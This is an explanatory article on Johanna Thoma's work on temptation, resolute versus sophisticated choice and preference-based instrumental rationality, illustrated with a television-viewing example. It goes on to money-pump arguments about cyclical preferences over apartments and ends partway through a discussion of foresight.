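# Johanna Thoma on temptation, resolute choice and preference-based instrumental rationality

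## Temptation as a change of preference

Johanna Thoma is a philosopher of practical rationality. According to the University of Bayreuth's page *Prof. Dr. Johanna Thoma*, she worked at the London School of Economics from 2016, completed a doctorate at Toronto in 2017 and became Professor for Ethics at Bayreuth in 2023. She argues that a theory that judges actions only by the agent's own preferences cannot show that resisting temptation is rational. She also argues that the same assumption about preferences undermines the money-pump argument, a standard argument that a rational person's preferences cannot run in a circle.

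Thoma's question comes from the study of dynamic choice, the part of decision theory that deals with sequences of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines a dynamic choice problem as one in which a series of choices serves a person's concerns badly even though each single choice seems to serve them well. Temptation is a common source of such problems. Decision theorists use the word for a temporary shift in preferences. For example, someone who wants to save for retirement may come to prefer a small indulgence each time she could pay into the fund, and regret it soon afterwards.

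Experimental psychologists have linked many of these shifts to how people and other animals discount future rewards. Suppose a person values a reward by dividing its size by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Today, a reward of 10 that is ten days away is worth 10/11, or about 0.9, to her, and a reward of 15 that is thirteen days away is worth 15/14, or about 1.1, so she prefers to wait for the larger one. Ten days later, the smaller reward is available immediately and worth 10, while the larger one is still three days away and worth 15/4, or 3.75. Her preference has reversed, although she has learned nothing new about either reward.

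Temptation in this sense differs from weakness of will as philosophers have traditionally discussed it. A weak-willed person judges that she ought to stop but carries on anyway. Philosophers have long asked whether this is possible at all, and Socrates denied that it is. A tempted person instead comes to prefer the indulgence at the crucial moment. Thoma draws this contrast in her dissertation, *Advice for the Steady* (2017), and cites the philosopher Richard Holton, who argues that people in tempting situations often do adjust their preferences in favour of giving in. The question about temptation is whether someone whose preferences have shifted could rationally act against them.

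### The television example

Thoma works with a single example throughout, which she sets out most fully in the chapter *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), published in 2018. A viewer likes to stream a television show during her afternoon coffee break. Three outcomes are possible, where an outcome is a full description of everything the agent cares about in what an action brings about:

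- O0: she watches nothing, gets all her work done and has a boring break.
- O1: she watches one episode, has an interesting break and still gets all her work done.
- O2: she watches two episodes and does not get her work done.

Her preferences depend on the time. The break starts at t1, the first episode has ended at t2, and by t3 the second is over as well. With "≻" for "she strictly prefers the outcome on the left", her rankings are:

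- t1: O1 ≻ O0 ≻ O2
- t2: O2 ≻ O1 ≻ O0
- t3: O1 ≻ O0 ≻ O2

The decision tree has two forks. At t1 the viewer either leaves the television off and gets O0, or watches one episode and reaches the fork at t2. There she either stops and gets O1, or watches a second episode and gets O2. She knows all of this from the start, including how her ranking will change. There are no chance events, so after the first episode only her own choice at t2 determines whether she gets O1.

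### Three ways through the tree

A naive chooser treats every path through the tree as open to her and sets off on the one she currently likes best. The naive viewer therefore starts the first episode at t1, aiming for O1. At t2 she prefers to carry on, so she does, and she ends with O2, which she ranked last at t1 and will rank last again when the break is over. Her mistake at t1 was to ignore what she knew about her later preferences.

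The sophisticated chooser avoids this mistake by reasoning backwards from the last choice. The sophisticated viewer predicts that if she reaches t2, she will prefer O2 to O1 and watch the second episode. Starting the first episode therefore amounts to choosing O2. At t1 she ranks O0 above O2, so she leaves the television off. Edward McClennen, the best-known defender of resolute choice, credits the contrast between naive and sophisticated choice to an article by the economist Robert Strotz, and in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) he uses Strotz's word "myopic" for the naive chooser.

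Ulysses reasons in the same way in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. He would most like to sail past the sirens unbound and continue home, but he predicts that their song will make him want to stay on their island for good. He therefore has his crew tie him to the mast, accepting some humiliation in order to get home. The viewer has no such restraint available, so she commits herself by giving up the first episode.

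A resolute chooser compares whole plans at the outset, adopts the one she prefers and carries it out. The resolute viewer plans at t1 to watch one episode and stop. At t2 she stops, although she would now rather go on, and she gets O1. Her choice at t2 is counter-preferential, meaning that she takes one option while preferring another available one.

| Way of choosing | At t1 | At t2 | Outcome | Its rank at t1, t2 and t3 |
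|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | watches | watches again | O2 | last, first, last |
| Sophisticated | does not watch | never gets there | O0 | second, last, second |
| Resolute | watches | stops | O1 | first, second, first |

O1 ranks above O0 in all three rankings. The sophisticated viewer therefore has a complaint that the naive viewer lacks, because her result is worse than O1 by every ranking she holds at any time. The naive viewer's result looks bad at t1 and t3, but it is exactly what she wants at t2. (If the sophisticated viewer never starts the first episode, she may never acquire the t2 ranking, but then she keeps the t1 ranking, which also places O1 above O0.) As Thoma points out, the viewer gives up the first episode in order to pre-commit, and gains only what she could have had without giving it up, had she been able to stop.

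In *Negotiating with myself*, Thoma (2016) gives a version with higher stakes. You could attend a useful conference in a beautiful city. You think it best to go and spend the evenings working, but you would rather stay at home than go and spend them on the beach. You expect that once you are there, a cocktail by the sea or friends urging you to join them will change your mind. So you stay at home, although even when tempted on the beach, you would have preferred the working trip to no trip.

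A defender of sophisticated choice can answer that O1 was never really available. If the viewer is certain that she will watch a second episode, she will not carry out a plan to watch only one, so she loses nothing by dropping it. But she is certain because she expects to act rationally at t2 and assumes that this means following the preferences she has then. Anyone who thinks that a rational person could stop after one episode will reject this assumption and count missing the episode as a real loss.

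Resolute choice has its own difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, choosing against one's preferences in order to keep to a plan seems to defy the notion of preference. Adding that the viewer cares about keeping her resolutions doesn't help. If she does, the description of O1 should already include the kept resolution. At t2, she takes this into account and still ranks O2 highest.

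How strong this point is depends on what a preference is. Many economists understand a preference as a disposition to choose, so a viewer who stops after one episode has shown that she preferred to stop. Thoma means an attitude that ranks one outcome above another. A person can have such an attitude and fail to act on it, so counter-preferential choice is possible, though it may not be rational.

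### Preferences as the standard

The rationality at issue is instrumental. A person is instrumentally rational, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), "insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends". On the traditional account, her ends are things she desires. The viewer desires an interesting break and a finished day's work, and one episode is a good means to both.

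Standard decision theory starts from preferences between pairs of outcomes, not from ends or desires. If an agent's preferences are complete (she can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (she prefers x to z whenever she prefers x to y and y to z), then one can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that a preferred outcome always has the higher number. For the viewer at t1, the utilities of O1, O0 and O2 could be 3, 2 and 1, or equally 100, 99 and 0. Under certainty, maximizing utility therefore only means choosing an action whose outcome ranks no lower in your preferences than any other available outcome. Because the numbers represent only the order of her preferences, adding up the viewer's utilities at t1, t2 and t3 cannot settle the television case.

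How could maximization, understood like this, be a requirement of *instrumental* rationality? Thoma begins with a broad conception, which she finds in Bernard Williams, on which we assess an action by the agent's own pro-attitudes: her desires, preferences, plans or commitments. This leaves open which of these attitudes should be the standard for judging her actions. The usual assumption, which Thoma calls preference-based instrumental rationality, is that the standard is the agent's preferences over the objects of choice. When the agent knows what each action will lead to, the objects of choice are outcomes. When she is uncertain, they are prospects, which assign outcomes to chances or to states of the world.

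This departs from the traditional account in two respects. First, preferences are comparative, whereas a person can desire something without comparing it to anything else. Second, complete outcomes now serve as ends, which Thoma regards as the more important departure. A traditional theorist can explain that the viewer ranks O1 above O2 at t1 because she wants her work done, and this matters more to her than a second episode. The theorist can also ask whether the ranking does justice to what the viewer wants. If preferences are themselves the standard, there is no deeper attitude to check them against, and the viewer's ranking at t2 has the same standing at t2 as her ranking at t1 had at t1.

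Thoma says the assumption is widespread, often implicit and seldom argued for. Her examples support this, at least for philosophers. David Gauthier treats preferences as primary and holds that we may infer a person's ends from them. Robert Nozick likewise derives desires from preferences. Christopher Morris and Arthur Ripstein write of ends that form a complete and transitive ranking, which is how decision theorists describe outcomes. Economists who understand preferences as dispositions to choose are a different case, since they would have to look elsewhere for the standard of instrumental rationality.

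Once preferences are the standard, maximization seems to follow, because taking the outcome she ranks highest is the only way for an agent to frustrate none of her preferences among the available outcomes. Thoma specifies that the relevant preferences are those the agent holds when she acts, not all those she has ever held or will hold. At t2, the viewer should therefore watch the second episode. If she is certain at t1 that she will do so, then by the same rule she should leave the television off. An agent who maximizes at every moment, and knows that she will, is thus a sophisticated chooser.

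### The puzzle

Giving in to temptation looks instrumentally irrational, because a viewer who would give in does worse by her own standards than one who would not. This holds even for the sophisticated viewer, who never watches a second episode, because she skips the first one knowing that she would go on to watch the second. Yet resisting also looks instrumentally irrational, because at t2 the viewer would have to choose O1 while preferring O2, and her preferences are supposed to be the standard. Either instrumental rationality does not require maximization at every moment, or it is not instrumentally rational to resist temptation. Many philosophers find the second conclusion hard to believe, and Gauthier and McClennen have defended resolute choice to avoid it.

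Someone who holds a Humean theory of practical rationality cannot escape the problem by saying that a fully rational viewer would never start to want a second episode. On this theory, a person should take the best means to her ends, and reason has nothing to add about which ends to have. David Hume wrote that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", and he held that someone can prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger without going against reason. (Scholars dispute whether Hume himself held the theory that now bears his name.) For a Humean, a person who prefers the scratched finger and a person who prefers the end of the world are equally rational. Thoma asks why it should then be irrational for one person to have the first preference on Monday and the second on Tuesday. Likewise, if neither of the viewer's rankings of the three outcomes is irrational,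 a Humean needs some further reason to object when she moves from one to the other.

Someone who thinks that our reasons depend on what is really valuable can object more easily, by saying that a finished day's work is worth more than a second episode, whatever the viewer prefers at t2. She may be right, but she is criticizing the viewer's ends, which a theory of instrumental rationality does not cover. Even decision theorists who believe that some ends are irrational usually leave that question to another part of philosophy.

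Thoma claims only that a change of preference is not irrational in itself. This is weaker than Brian Hedden's view that every requirement of rationality concerns a person's attitudes and choices at a single time. On Thoma's view, a change of preference might still be irrational because of its bad consequences for the agent, just as it might sometimes be rational because of its good ones. The viewer, for example, ends up with O0 even though she prefers O1 at every point. Gauthier and McClennen base their case for resolution on bad consequences of this kind.

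## Two arguments for resisting temptation and Thoma's objections

Gauthier and McClennen each argue that someone who can act against her present preferences does better by her own standards than someone who cannot. Gauthier compares general ways of deliberating and judges a single act by whether the best of them supports it. McClennen treats a person's selves at different times as a group whose members can all gain by cooperating. Thoma replies that both arguments fail if the agent's preferences are the standard, and that we rarely need them if the standard is something else.

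### Gauthier's two farmers

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, adapts a story from Hume about two neighbouring farmers. Farmer A's crops ripen next week and farmer B's a week later. Both would do better harvesting the two fields together than working alone. But once B has helped him, A only loses by helping in return. He is indifferent to B, and he need not worry about his reputation, because he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida. If A considers only how his life will go from then on, he will not help. B can predict this, so he does not help A, and each farmer harvests alone.

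A could avoid this result by assuring B that he will return the favour. Gauthier supposes that A is a poor deceiver and B a good judge of sincerity, so only a sincere assurance will work. But A cannot sincerely assure B that he will do something he expects to have sufficient reason not to do. So if A takes his reasons directly from the aim that his life go as well as possible, he cannot give the assurance, and his life goes worse.

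Gauthier changes the account of rationality rather than concluding that A should make himself irrational by persuading himself that he will have a reason to help when he will not. On Gauthier's account, a deliberative procedure is rational if and only if using it best promotes the agent's aim. Its effects include both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. A single act is rational if and only if a rational procedure supports it. Thoma calls this a two-tier argument because the agent's aim bears on procedures directly and on acts only through procedures. It can therefore be rational for A to help B even though, at that moment, not helping would be better for him.

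Gauthier thinks that whether you should keep an assurance depends on whether you now expect to do at least as well by keeping it as you would have done by giving none. Suppose you promise to meet someone tomorrow come what may, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an important interview. You would have done better to promise nothing, so you may break the promise. Now suppose you offer $100 for something that is worth $100 to you, although the owner would have accepted $50. You could have made a better offer, but you do no worse by paying than if you had offered nothing, so Gauthier thinks you should pay.

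You apply this test using what you know when it is time to act. In one of Gauthier's examples, mutual help has a 0.8 chance of being worth 8 to A and a 0.2 chance of being worth 0, while harvesting alone is worth 5. An unconditional assurance offers A an average of 6.4, so it looks worth giving. But if A is unlucky, keeping it would leave him with 0, so the test allows him to break it. The only promise he can sincerely make is therefore to help if he is lucky. That promise is worth 8 on average to B, who can get 9 by not helping, so B refuses. Gauthier accepts this drawback and concludes that no account of reasons can make a person's life go best as judged from every point in time.

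In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, Thoma applies the test to the television viewer. Suppose the viewer resolves at t1 to watch only one episode. Without a resolution, she would have made a sophisticated choice and ended with O0. If she keeps her resolution, she gets O1, which she prefers to O0 even at t2, so the test supports stopping after one episode.

### The best procedure at t2

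Many philosophers reject the two-tier structure itself. According to Michael Bratman, the standard view is that an act's rationality depends on how well it serves the agent's preferences when she acts. Denying this seems to put her under the "dead hand of the past". Thoma has some sympathy with this complaint, but her main objection would hold even if Gauthier were right about the farmers.

Each farmer's preferences over the outcomes stay the same throughout. A therefore has one fixed ranking by which to compare procedures, and by that ranking he does better if he can give assurances and keep them. The viewer's ranking changes between t1 and t2. By her preferences at t1, the best procedure leads her to watch one episode and stop. By her preferences at t2, the best procedure leads her to resolve to watch two episodes and then watch both. Gauthier's procedure does not allow this, because at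 t1 she ranks O2 below O0 and would do better with no resolution at all. His procedure is therefore not the best one by her preferences at t2, when she has to resist. Assessing procedures instead of acts does not protect her from her new preferences, because she now judges the procedures by them too.

Gauthier had not settled this kind of case. In a footnote to *Assure and Threaten*, he sets aside changes of mind caused by altered values and priorities. According to Thoma, he extended the argument to temptation in 1996 but doubted this extension in 1997, because a person does not regard her earlier selves as ends in themselves, the way she regards other people. Thoma agrees that the cases differ but thinks Gauthier cannot use this difference, because a duty to treat people as ends is not a requirement of *instrumental* rationality.

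A defender of Gauthier could reply that the two-episode procedure was never a real option, because the viewer would not have adopted it at t1. But excluding it for that reason lets her earlier preferences override her present ones, and preference-based instrumental rationality gives her no reason to allow that.

In his 1997 paper, Gauthier proposes instead that a person should always act on her "vanishing point" preferences, which are her preferences about similar choices in the future. The viewer may want a second episode now but prefer to watch only one tomorrow. Even while tempted, she will agree that always resisting is better than always giving in. Thoma answers that the viewer would like a third procedure even more, which is to resist on all other days and make an exception just this once. Instrumental rationality does not require her to treat similar choices alike. One could add that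 people who make no exceptions do better in life, but by the viewer's preferences at t2 it would be better still to make one exception to that rule too.

This reply assumes that a single exception is possible. Pettigrew's *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality* reviews the volume that contains Thoma's chapter. It reports Arif Ahmed's argument, from the same volume, that resisting today is evidence that one will resist in future. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act partly by what it is evidence for, so it may give the viewer good reason to stop. But if the evidence about future breaks makes her prefer stopping today, stopping is not against her preferences. Ahmed's argument therefore does not show that counter-preferential choice is rational.

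### McClennen's cooperating time slices

McClennen starts from the change in preferences. He considers the agent's time slices, meaning the agent as she is at each time, and looks for Pareto improvements, which make at least one slice better off and none worse off. All three of the viewer's slices prefer the resolute result, O1, to the sophisticated one, O0, so resolution is a Pareto improvement. No further Pareto improvement is possible, because moving from O1 to O2 would make the slices at t1 and t3 worse off.

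McClennen's argument depends on the comparison with O0. Suppose a host will offer the viewer dessert this evening whatever she does now, and she will want it then. If she refuses, her earlier and later slices get what they prefer but the slice at dinner does not, so refusing is not a Pareto improvement over accepting. The argument therefore covers only temptations that a person would otherwise give something up to avoid, as the sophisticated viewer gives up the first episode.

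Thoma considers whether the slice at t2 should do her part because agents ought to aim at outcomes that are optimal across their time slices. She rejects this reason, since a person may not care about the preferences she had earlier or will have later. She thinks McClennen's argument is better understood by analogy with the farmers. Each farmer has a reason to cooperate because he himself gains from it, though neither aims at a Pareto improvement. Likewise, each slice of the viewer gains from a rule that makes O1 possible.

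Thoma argues that this analogy fails however we think of time slices. Suppose first that they are separate agents who exist one after another. The slice at t2 then had no part in making the resolution. Thoma compares this slice to a farmer who harvests half his field, takes a break and comes back to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest. Even if the farmer knows that his neighbour expected help in return, refusing to help is not instrumentally irrational unless he cares about being nice or about social norms.

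Suppose instead that the slices are stages of one agent. Then the viewer made the resolution herself, but she has since changed her mind. Thoma imagines that A has promised to help B harvest, but B suddenly takes a dislike to A and would now rather harvest alone. It would be bizarre for A to insist on helping. Likewise, the viewer has no reason to serve preferences she has given up.

The analogy works only if the slices are close enough for the later one to regard the resolution as her own, yet separate enough that her preferences do not replace the earlier ones. Thoma does not see how both conditions could hold. Her objection challenges McClennen but does not prove that no such account is possible.

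McClennen's view seems to lie in this middle ground. According to Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, he does not regard the later self as completely independent of the earlier one. In the chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, Piper adds that McClennen wants a plan to be defensible both when the agent makes it and when she carries it out, because planning saves resources that she values at both times. For the viewer, that resource is the first episode. But by t2 she has already watched it, and she will not lose it by watching a second.

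### Replies from Pettigrew and Gold

Pettigrew answers Thoma's challenge by comparing a person to an activist group whose members take turns to lead. Whoever is in charge may give extra weight to her own preferences, but must give some weight to everyone else's. He thinks the slice at t2 will often have to resist temptation under this rule. Suppose O1 is worth 10, 4 and 10 to the viewer's three slices, and O2 is worth 0, 8 and 0. If the slice at t2 counts her own values three times, O1 scores 32 and O2 scores 24, so she should stop. If she counts them six times, O1 scores 44 and O2 scores 48, so she should choose O2.

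This calculation needs more than the rankings in Thoma's example, because it compares how much each outcome matters to different slices. It also assumes that the slice in charge must consider the others. Thoma would accept that many people care about their past and future preferences, but she denies that instrumental rationality requires them to.

Natalie Gold (2021), in *Guard against temptation*, gives a fuller reply using team reasoning, a theory of how people act as members of a group. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. A player who asks "What should I do?" will defect, but one who identifies with the group asks "What should we do?", concludes that everyone should cooperate, and plays her part. Gold applies this to a single person over time. Her example is someone who wants one biscuit with her coffee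 but knows that after the first she will want a second. At that point she can ask what would be best for her as a person over time, and do her present part in it.

Gold distinguishes this from merely caring about one's other time slices. Suppose passing an exam takes a minimum number of hours of study. A slice who gives equal weight to every slice may still see no point in studying tonight if she expects the others to study too little. On Gold's account, a slice who identifies with the person can treat tonight's study as her part of a shared plan.

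Gold answers Thoma's dilemma by separating two levels of agency, the time slice and the person. At the first level, the slices can be separate from one another, and Gold grants that later preferences override earlier ones. But every slice also belongs to the same person, whose judgement about the biscuits has not changed. An early slice can work out the best plan for the person and store it in memory as an intention. A later slice who identifies with the person only has to remember her part and carry it out. Remembering the plan may also prompt her to identify with the person.

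This explains coherently how a resolution could belong to the later slice. But Gold does not claim that instrumental rationality requires anyone to identify with the person. It is rational for a slice to resist if it identifies with the person, and to give in if it does not. Instrumental rationality cannot settle whether to identify with the person, because the ends one would use to decide depend on which agent one identifies with. Gold therefore looks for a non-instrumental reason, such as the need for a unified life in which to carry out long projects, or the end of governing oneself over time. She also assumes that the person's judgement stays the same throughout the temptation. If that judgement is the standard, it already favours stopping, so team reasoning explains how a person can act on it but does not supply the reason to resist.

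### When preferences are not the standard

So far Thoma has assumed that the agent's preferences are the standard of instrumental rationality. She then considers whether Gauthier's and McClennen's arguments do better if the standard is the agent's underlying desires, which preferences can express well or badly. She first supposes that only one ranking expresses these desires correctly at any given time. If the correct ranking changes between t1 and t2, the standard changes too, and both arguments fail as before. If the correct ranking stays the same and places O1 first, the viewer's preference for a second episode is a mistake. The viewer should then stop because stopping serves her desires best, and she can use any means that gets her to stop. Neither Gauthier's procedures nor McClennen's cooperation is needed to show this.

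Thoma's case for this way of thinking depends on whether preferences can be mistaken by the agent's own standards. Her main reason for thinking they can, given in the later paper *Preferences* (2024), is based on how people deliberate. Someone with a difficult choice usually begins with what counts for and against each option, such as more money or less pain, and forms an overall preference only near the end. She can go wrong in this last step, for instance by giving too little weight to something she cares about. Thoma thinks that rationality then requires her to serve the attitudes she started from.

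Thoma also appeals to means paternalism, which is intervening in people's choices only to help them achieve their own ends. Economists who advise on such interventions try to work out what people would have preferred without certain errors, so they treat some actual preferences as mistaken by the person's own standards. But she calls this a weak case. The economists could be wrong. They also usually infer preferences from behaviour, and a mistaken choice does not show that the attitude behind it was mistaken.

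Even if preferences can be mistaken, the viewer's preference at t2 need not be. Her quick return to her earlier ranking is some evidence that she was briefly confused about what she wanted, but not proof, because real desires can be brief too. A person who is hungry at noon and full an hour later was not mistaken about wanting lunch. Thoma also mentions an example from the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, in which a woman makes a well-informed resolution to give birth without an epidural and asks for one during labour. Her request may express what she cares about better than her resolution did. If so, instrumental rationality requires her to give in to the "temptation". Pettigrew describes Thoma as holding that a tempted person's considered evaluation stays constant, but in the chapter she says only that this may be true, depending on the case.

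A two-tier argument can still have some force, but only under non-uniqueness, when several rankings express the agent's desires equally well. Suppose the viewer's desires leave open how to trade a second episode against finished work, so that her t1 and t2 rankings are both acceptable throughout. If she moves from one to the other and chooses in the sophisticated way, she ends with O0, which both rankings place below O1, so she does worse by any acceptable standard. She can avoid this with a procedure that keeps her to one ranking, or makes her act as if she had kept to it. If she keeps to her t1 ranking, she gets O1.

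Thoma's objection to Gauthier does not apply here, because the viewer can judge the procedure by the same desires at t1 and t2. But the argument supports consistency more than self-restraint. A viewer who had the t2 ranking from the start and kept to it would watch both episodes without being irrational. Thoma regards this as a special case that fits only some real temptations, and she leaves open whether non-uniqueness is coherent.

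### Present and future attitudes

Thoma's objections depend on her assumption that only present attitudes count. Defenders of prudence deny this. They think the viewer has a reason at t2 to consider what she will want at t3, even if she does not care about it at t2. If they are right, Thoma's story about the unwanted help seems weaker, because the farmer's dislike of his neighbour might last, whereas the viewer will soon want to have stopped. If A knew that B would be grateful for the help by evening, it would be less bizarre for A to insist on helping.

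Thoma replies that a requirement to serve preferences one doesn't care about may be a requirement of rationality, but not of instrumental rationality. People differ in how much they care, and Gold cites psychological research in which those who felt more connected to their future selves were more willing to wait for a later reward. Thoma treats such concern as an attitude that a person may or may not have. If the viewer has it at t2, her ranking at t2 should already reflect it.

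Sergio Tenenbaum rejects the focus on single moments. The blog post *Rational Powers in Action II* summarizes his theory, on which instrumental rationality connects the ends a person pursues over time with the means she takes to them. If someone writes a book between 2010 and 2020, whether she pursues that end rationally depends on what she does over the whole period, and checking each moment separately cannot settle it. On such a view, throughout her break the viewer may be pursuing the end of finishing her work, whatever she prefers at t2. Tenenbaum and Thoma agree that preferences between options are not the basic standard, but Thoma still evaluates the viewer by what she cares about at t2.

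Thoma also replies to those who include past and future preferences in the standard. If the standard covers the whole period and favours O1, the viewer's ranking at t2 misrepresents it, and she should stop for that reason alone, without any need for Gauthier's or McClennen's argument. But this reply does not show that preferences can never justify resisting temptation. A theory could take the viewer's preferences at t1, t2 and t3 together as its standard. If it had some way of weighing them against one another, as Pettigrew's proposal does, it could recommend stopping after one episode. Thoma's case against resisting temptation on the basis of preferences therefore applies only to theories that count the agent's present preferences alone.

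## Money pumps and cyclical preferences

The tempted viewer's preferences change over time. Thoma thinks that preferences are also the wrong standard for someone whose preferences stay the same but run in a circle. In the dissertation, Thoma imagines a tenant choosing between three apartments with the same rent:

| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | garden | 5 minutes |
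| B | 70 m² | skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | brick wall | 30 minutes |

The tenant prefers B to A because it is larger and has a better view. She prefers C to B because it is larger still and closer to work. But she prefers A to C because it is closer to work and has a better view. Each time, the apartment she prefers is better in two of the three respects.

Suppose she has A, and a rental agency offers to swap it for B and then B for C. She accepts both offers. The agency then offers her A back for $25. She prefers A to C, and presumably still does at this price (if not, the agency can ask for less). So she pays, and ends up with the apartment she started with and $25 less (outcome A−). The agency could now start again, and her loss could also be free time or embarrassment instead of money. Many decision theorists conclude from such cases that cyclical preferences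 are irrational.

### Why preferences do not explain the mistake

Paying the $25 looks like a mistake, but the tenant's failure to maximize doesn't explain why. She could have had an apartment she prefers to the one she ends up with, but this would be just as true if she ended up with A, B or C without paying anything. Nor is it clear that she ought to maximize. The case for maximizing was that it frustrates none of an agent's preferences, but the tenant will frustrate one whatever she chooses. Thoma concludes that she needs a different rule, not that her preferences are irrational.

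Another answer is that different preferences would serve the tenant better. But if her preferences are the standard, we have to use the cycle itself to judge whether they would, and A− is just another option in it. She prefers B to A, C to B, A− to C, and A to A−. Nothing in this list shows that acting against the last preference is worse than acting against the others.

A rule that Thomas Schwartz proposed in 1972 illustrates the problem. The agent finds the smallest group of options such that she prefers nothing outside the group to anything in it, then picks any member. With only A, B and C, the group contains all three. The rule would exclude a tiny, windowless apartment with a two-hour commute, but not A−, because the tenant prefers A− to C. If the agency offered all three apartments at once and let her add an optional $25 to the price of A, the rule would permit her to pay it.

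Thoma's explanation is that the tenant desires money as well as a good apartment, and A− gives her less money than A with nothing in return. Chrisoula Andreou's principle P expresses this idea. According to P, it is irrational to end up, through one choice or several, with an option that differs from another only in one "dimension of concern" and is worse in that respect. A dimension of concern is a feature of outcomes, such as money or the length of a commute, so P appeals to more than preferences between whole outcomes.

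Thoma worries that P is too strict when desires change, because avoiding a loss may then require a choice that the agent's desires do not support when she makes it. She therefore proposes a weaker principle, Q. A series of choices is irrational under Q if it meets two conditions:

1. It leaves the agent with an outcome that is the same as one she could have had, except that it contains less of something she desires.
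2. Another series would have avoided such a loss, and her desires would have supported each choice in it at the time.

The tenant meets both conditions, since she could have accepted B and stayed there.

Even Q may be too strict. In an example from John Broome, Abraham sets out to sacrifice his son Isaac, as God has commanded, but turns back halfway up the mountain. Suppose he cannot compare obeying God with saving Isaac, so that either choice is permissible throughout. The outcome is the same as if he had stayed at home, except that Isaac no longer trusts him. This violates Q, although each of his choices was permissible. Thoma replies that an act can be irrational because of the series it belongs to, and that Abraham would seem more clearly irrational if he kept going up and down the mountain. But for now she treats Q as open to exceptions.

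### A rule that uses only preferences

In her dissertation, Thoma claims that no rule based only on preferences between outcomes could permit C and forbid A−. She points out that the tenant prefers each to one other option and prefers two other options to each. But in her 2024 paper on Andreou, she presents such a rule, the Uncovered Choice Rule, which Nicholas Miller introduced in work on tournaments.

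One option covers another if the agent prefers it to the other, and also prefers it to every option that the other beats. (One option "beats" another if she prefers it.) The rule forbids choosing an option that some available option covers. If the tenant also prefers B to A−, as she presumably does, her preferences are as follows:

| Option | Beats | Loses to | Covered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C, A− | B | nothing |
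| B | A, A− | C | nothing |
| C | B | A, A− | nothing |
| A− | C | A, B | A |

A covers A− because it beats A− and also beats C, the only option that A− beats. C loses to A and A−, but nothing covers it because it beats B, and neither A nor A− does. The Uncovered Choice Rule permits A, B and C and forbids A−. Thoma was right in 2017 that C and A− each have one win and two losses, but what the rule permits also depends on which options they beat.

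The rule gives this result only if the tenant considers all four options together. By the last offer, only C and A− are left, and the rule requires her to pay. Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that planning ahead does not solve the problem. The tenant can plan to end up with C, but once she has C, A is no longer available for free, and applying the rule again leads her to A−.

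Thoma therefore applies the rule to the whole series. The tenant must not knowingly end up with an option if something she could have had covers it. So she must refuse A− at some point, even if that means keeping C, which she likes less. This conflicts with Hedden's time-slice rationality, which confines rational requirements to single times. On that view, once A is no longer available for free, it doesn't matter that she could have kept it.

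Thoma argues here that Andreou already accepts requirements on whole series and so cannot object to this one. Thoma does not try to refute Hedden. Meeting this requirement is also less demanding for the tenant than resisting temptation is for the television viewer. Because the tenant's preferences stay the same throughout, she only has to take account of options she has given up, not act on preferences she no longer has.

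Hedden defends his view by comparing a person's time slices to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, who can both defect without being irrational. Gustafsson replies that the players face a dilemma only because they want different things. The tenant's time slices all have the same preferences, and each knows what the earlier ones did, so they should be able to avoid paying for nothing.

### Andreou's categories

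Andreou thinks difficult choices can give even rational people disorderly preferences. One of her main examples is Warren Quinn's self-torturer. He wears a device with many settings, from no pain to agony, and receives $10,000 each time he goes up by one. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one up, yet he prefers the first setting to the last.

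In *Choosing Well* (2023), Andreou argues that preferences alone cannot explain why the self-torturer should stop before reaching agony. She adds "categorial" appraisals, such as judging an option good or terrible, and holds that a rational person should not end up in a lower category than she could have reached. Because the categories have vague boundaries, no single step takes the self-torturer from a clearly good setting to a merely okay one. Andreou therefore applies her requirement to the whole series of steps.

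Thoma agrees that rational people can have cyclical preferences and sometimes have to choose against them, but she doubts that we need the categories. If the self-torturer's other preferences are sensible, the Uncovered Choice Rule already excludes agony, because a setting with little pain and a good deal of money will cover it. And if the tenant thinks all the apartments are great, even with $25 less, the categories cannot explain why she should avoid A−, so Andreou needs P to explain it.

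Thoma also thinks categorial appraisals have the same weakness as preferences. Both sum up whole options, so people can get either wrong. Someone might call A good and A− great, even though A− is just A with less money and she wants more money. The categories therefore cannot be the basic standard either.

Since the Uncovered Choice Rule uses only preferences, the apartment pump no longer shows that we need a different standard. Thoma's case now depends more on the possibility of mistaken preferences. Suppose the tenant mistakenly prefers A− to A, although she wants the $25. Then A− covers A, so the rule permits A− and forbids A. P still gives the right answer, because it appeals to her desire for money.

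In her book, Andreou objects to a related proposal. She thinks that if rationality can require someone to stick with an option even though she prefers another, it is ad hoc to forbid her to end up with something she likes less than what she started with. Thoma answers that the Uncovered Choice Rule is not ad hoc, because even in a single choice between A, B and C, it requires the tenant to take an option even though she prefers another. Andreou could also say that the rule depends on the self-torturer's preferences between distant settings, which he has because he finds some settings good and others terrible. Thoma could reply that the self-torturer's desires about pain and money explain both these preferences and the categories "good" and "terrible".

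### Foresight and resolution

So far, the tenant has taken each offer as it comes. If she knows about all the offers in advance, she can make a sophisticated choice by reasoning backwards. At the last offer, she would pay $25 to swap C for A. Accepting C at the second offer therefore means ending up with A−. She prefers B to A−, so she would keep B. The first offer is then a choice between A and B, so she takes B, stops there and loses nothing.

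But a more persistent trader can still exploit her. In a case that Thoma adapts from Wlodek Rabinowicz, the agency makes three offers whatever happens and repeats any offer the tenant refuses. At the third offer, she will always accept, because the next apartment in the cycle is always one she prefers. At the second offer, she reasons as follows:

- If she has B, accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to C. She prefers A−, so she accepts.
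- If she still has A, accepting leads to C and refusing leads to B. She prefers C, so she accepts.

At the first offer, accepting therefore leads to A− and refusing leads to C. She accepts, and foresight does not save her the $25.

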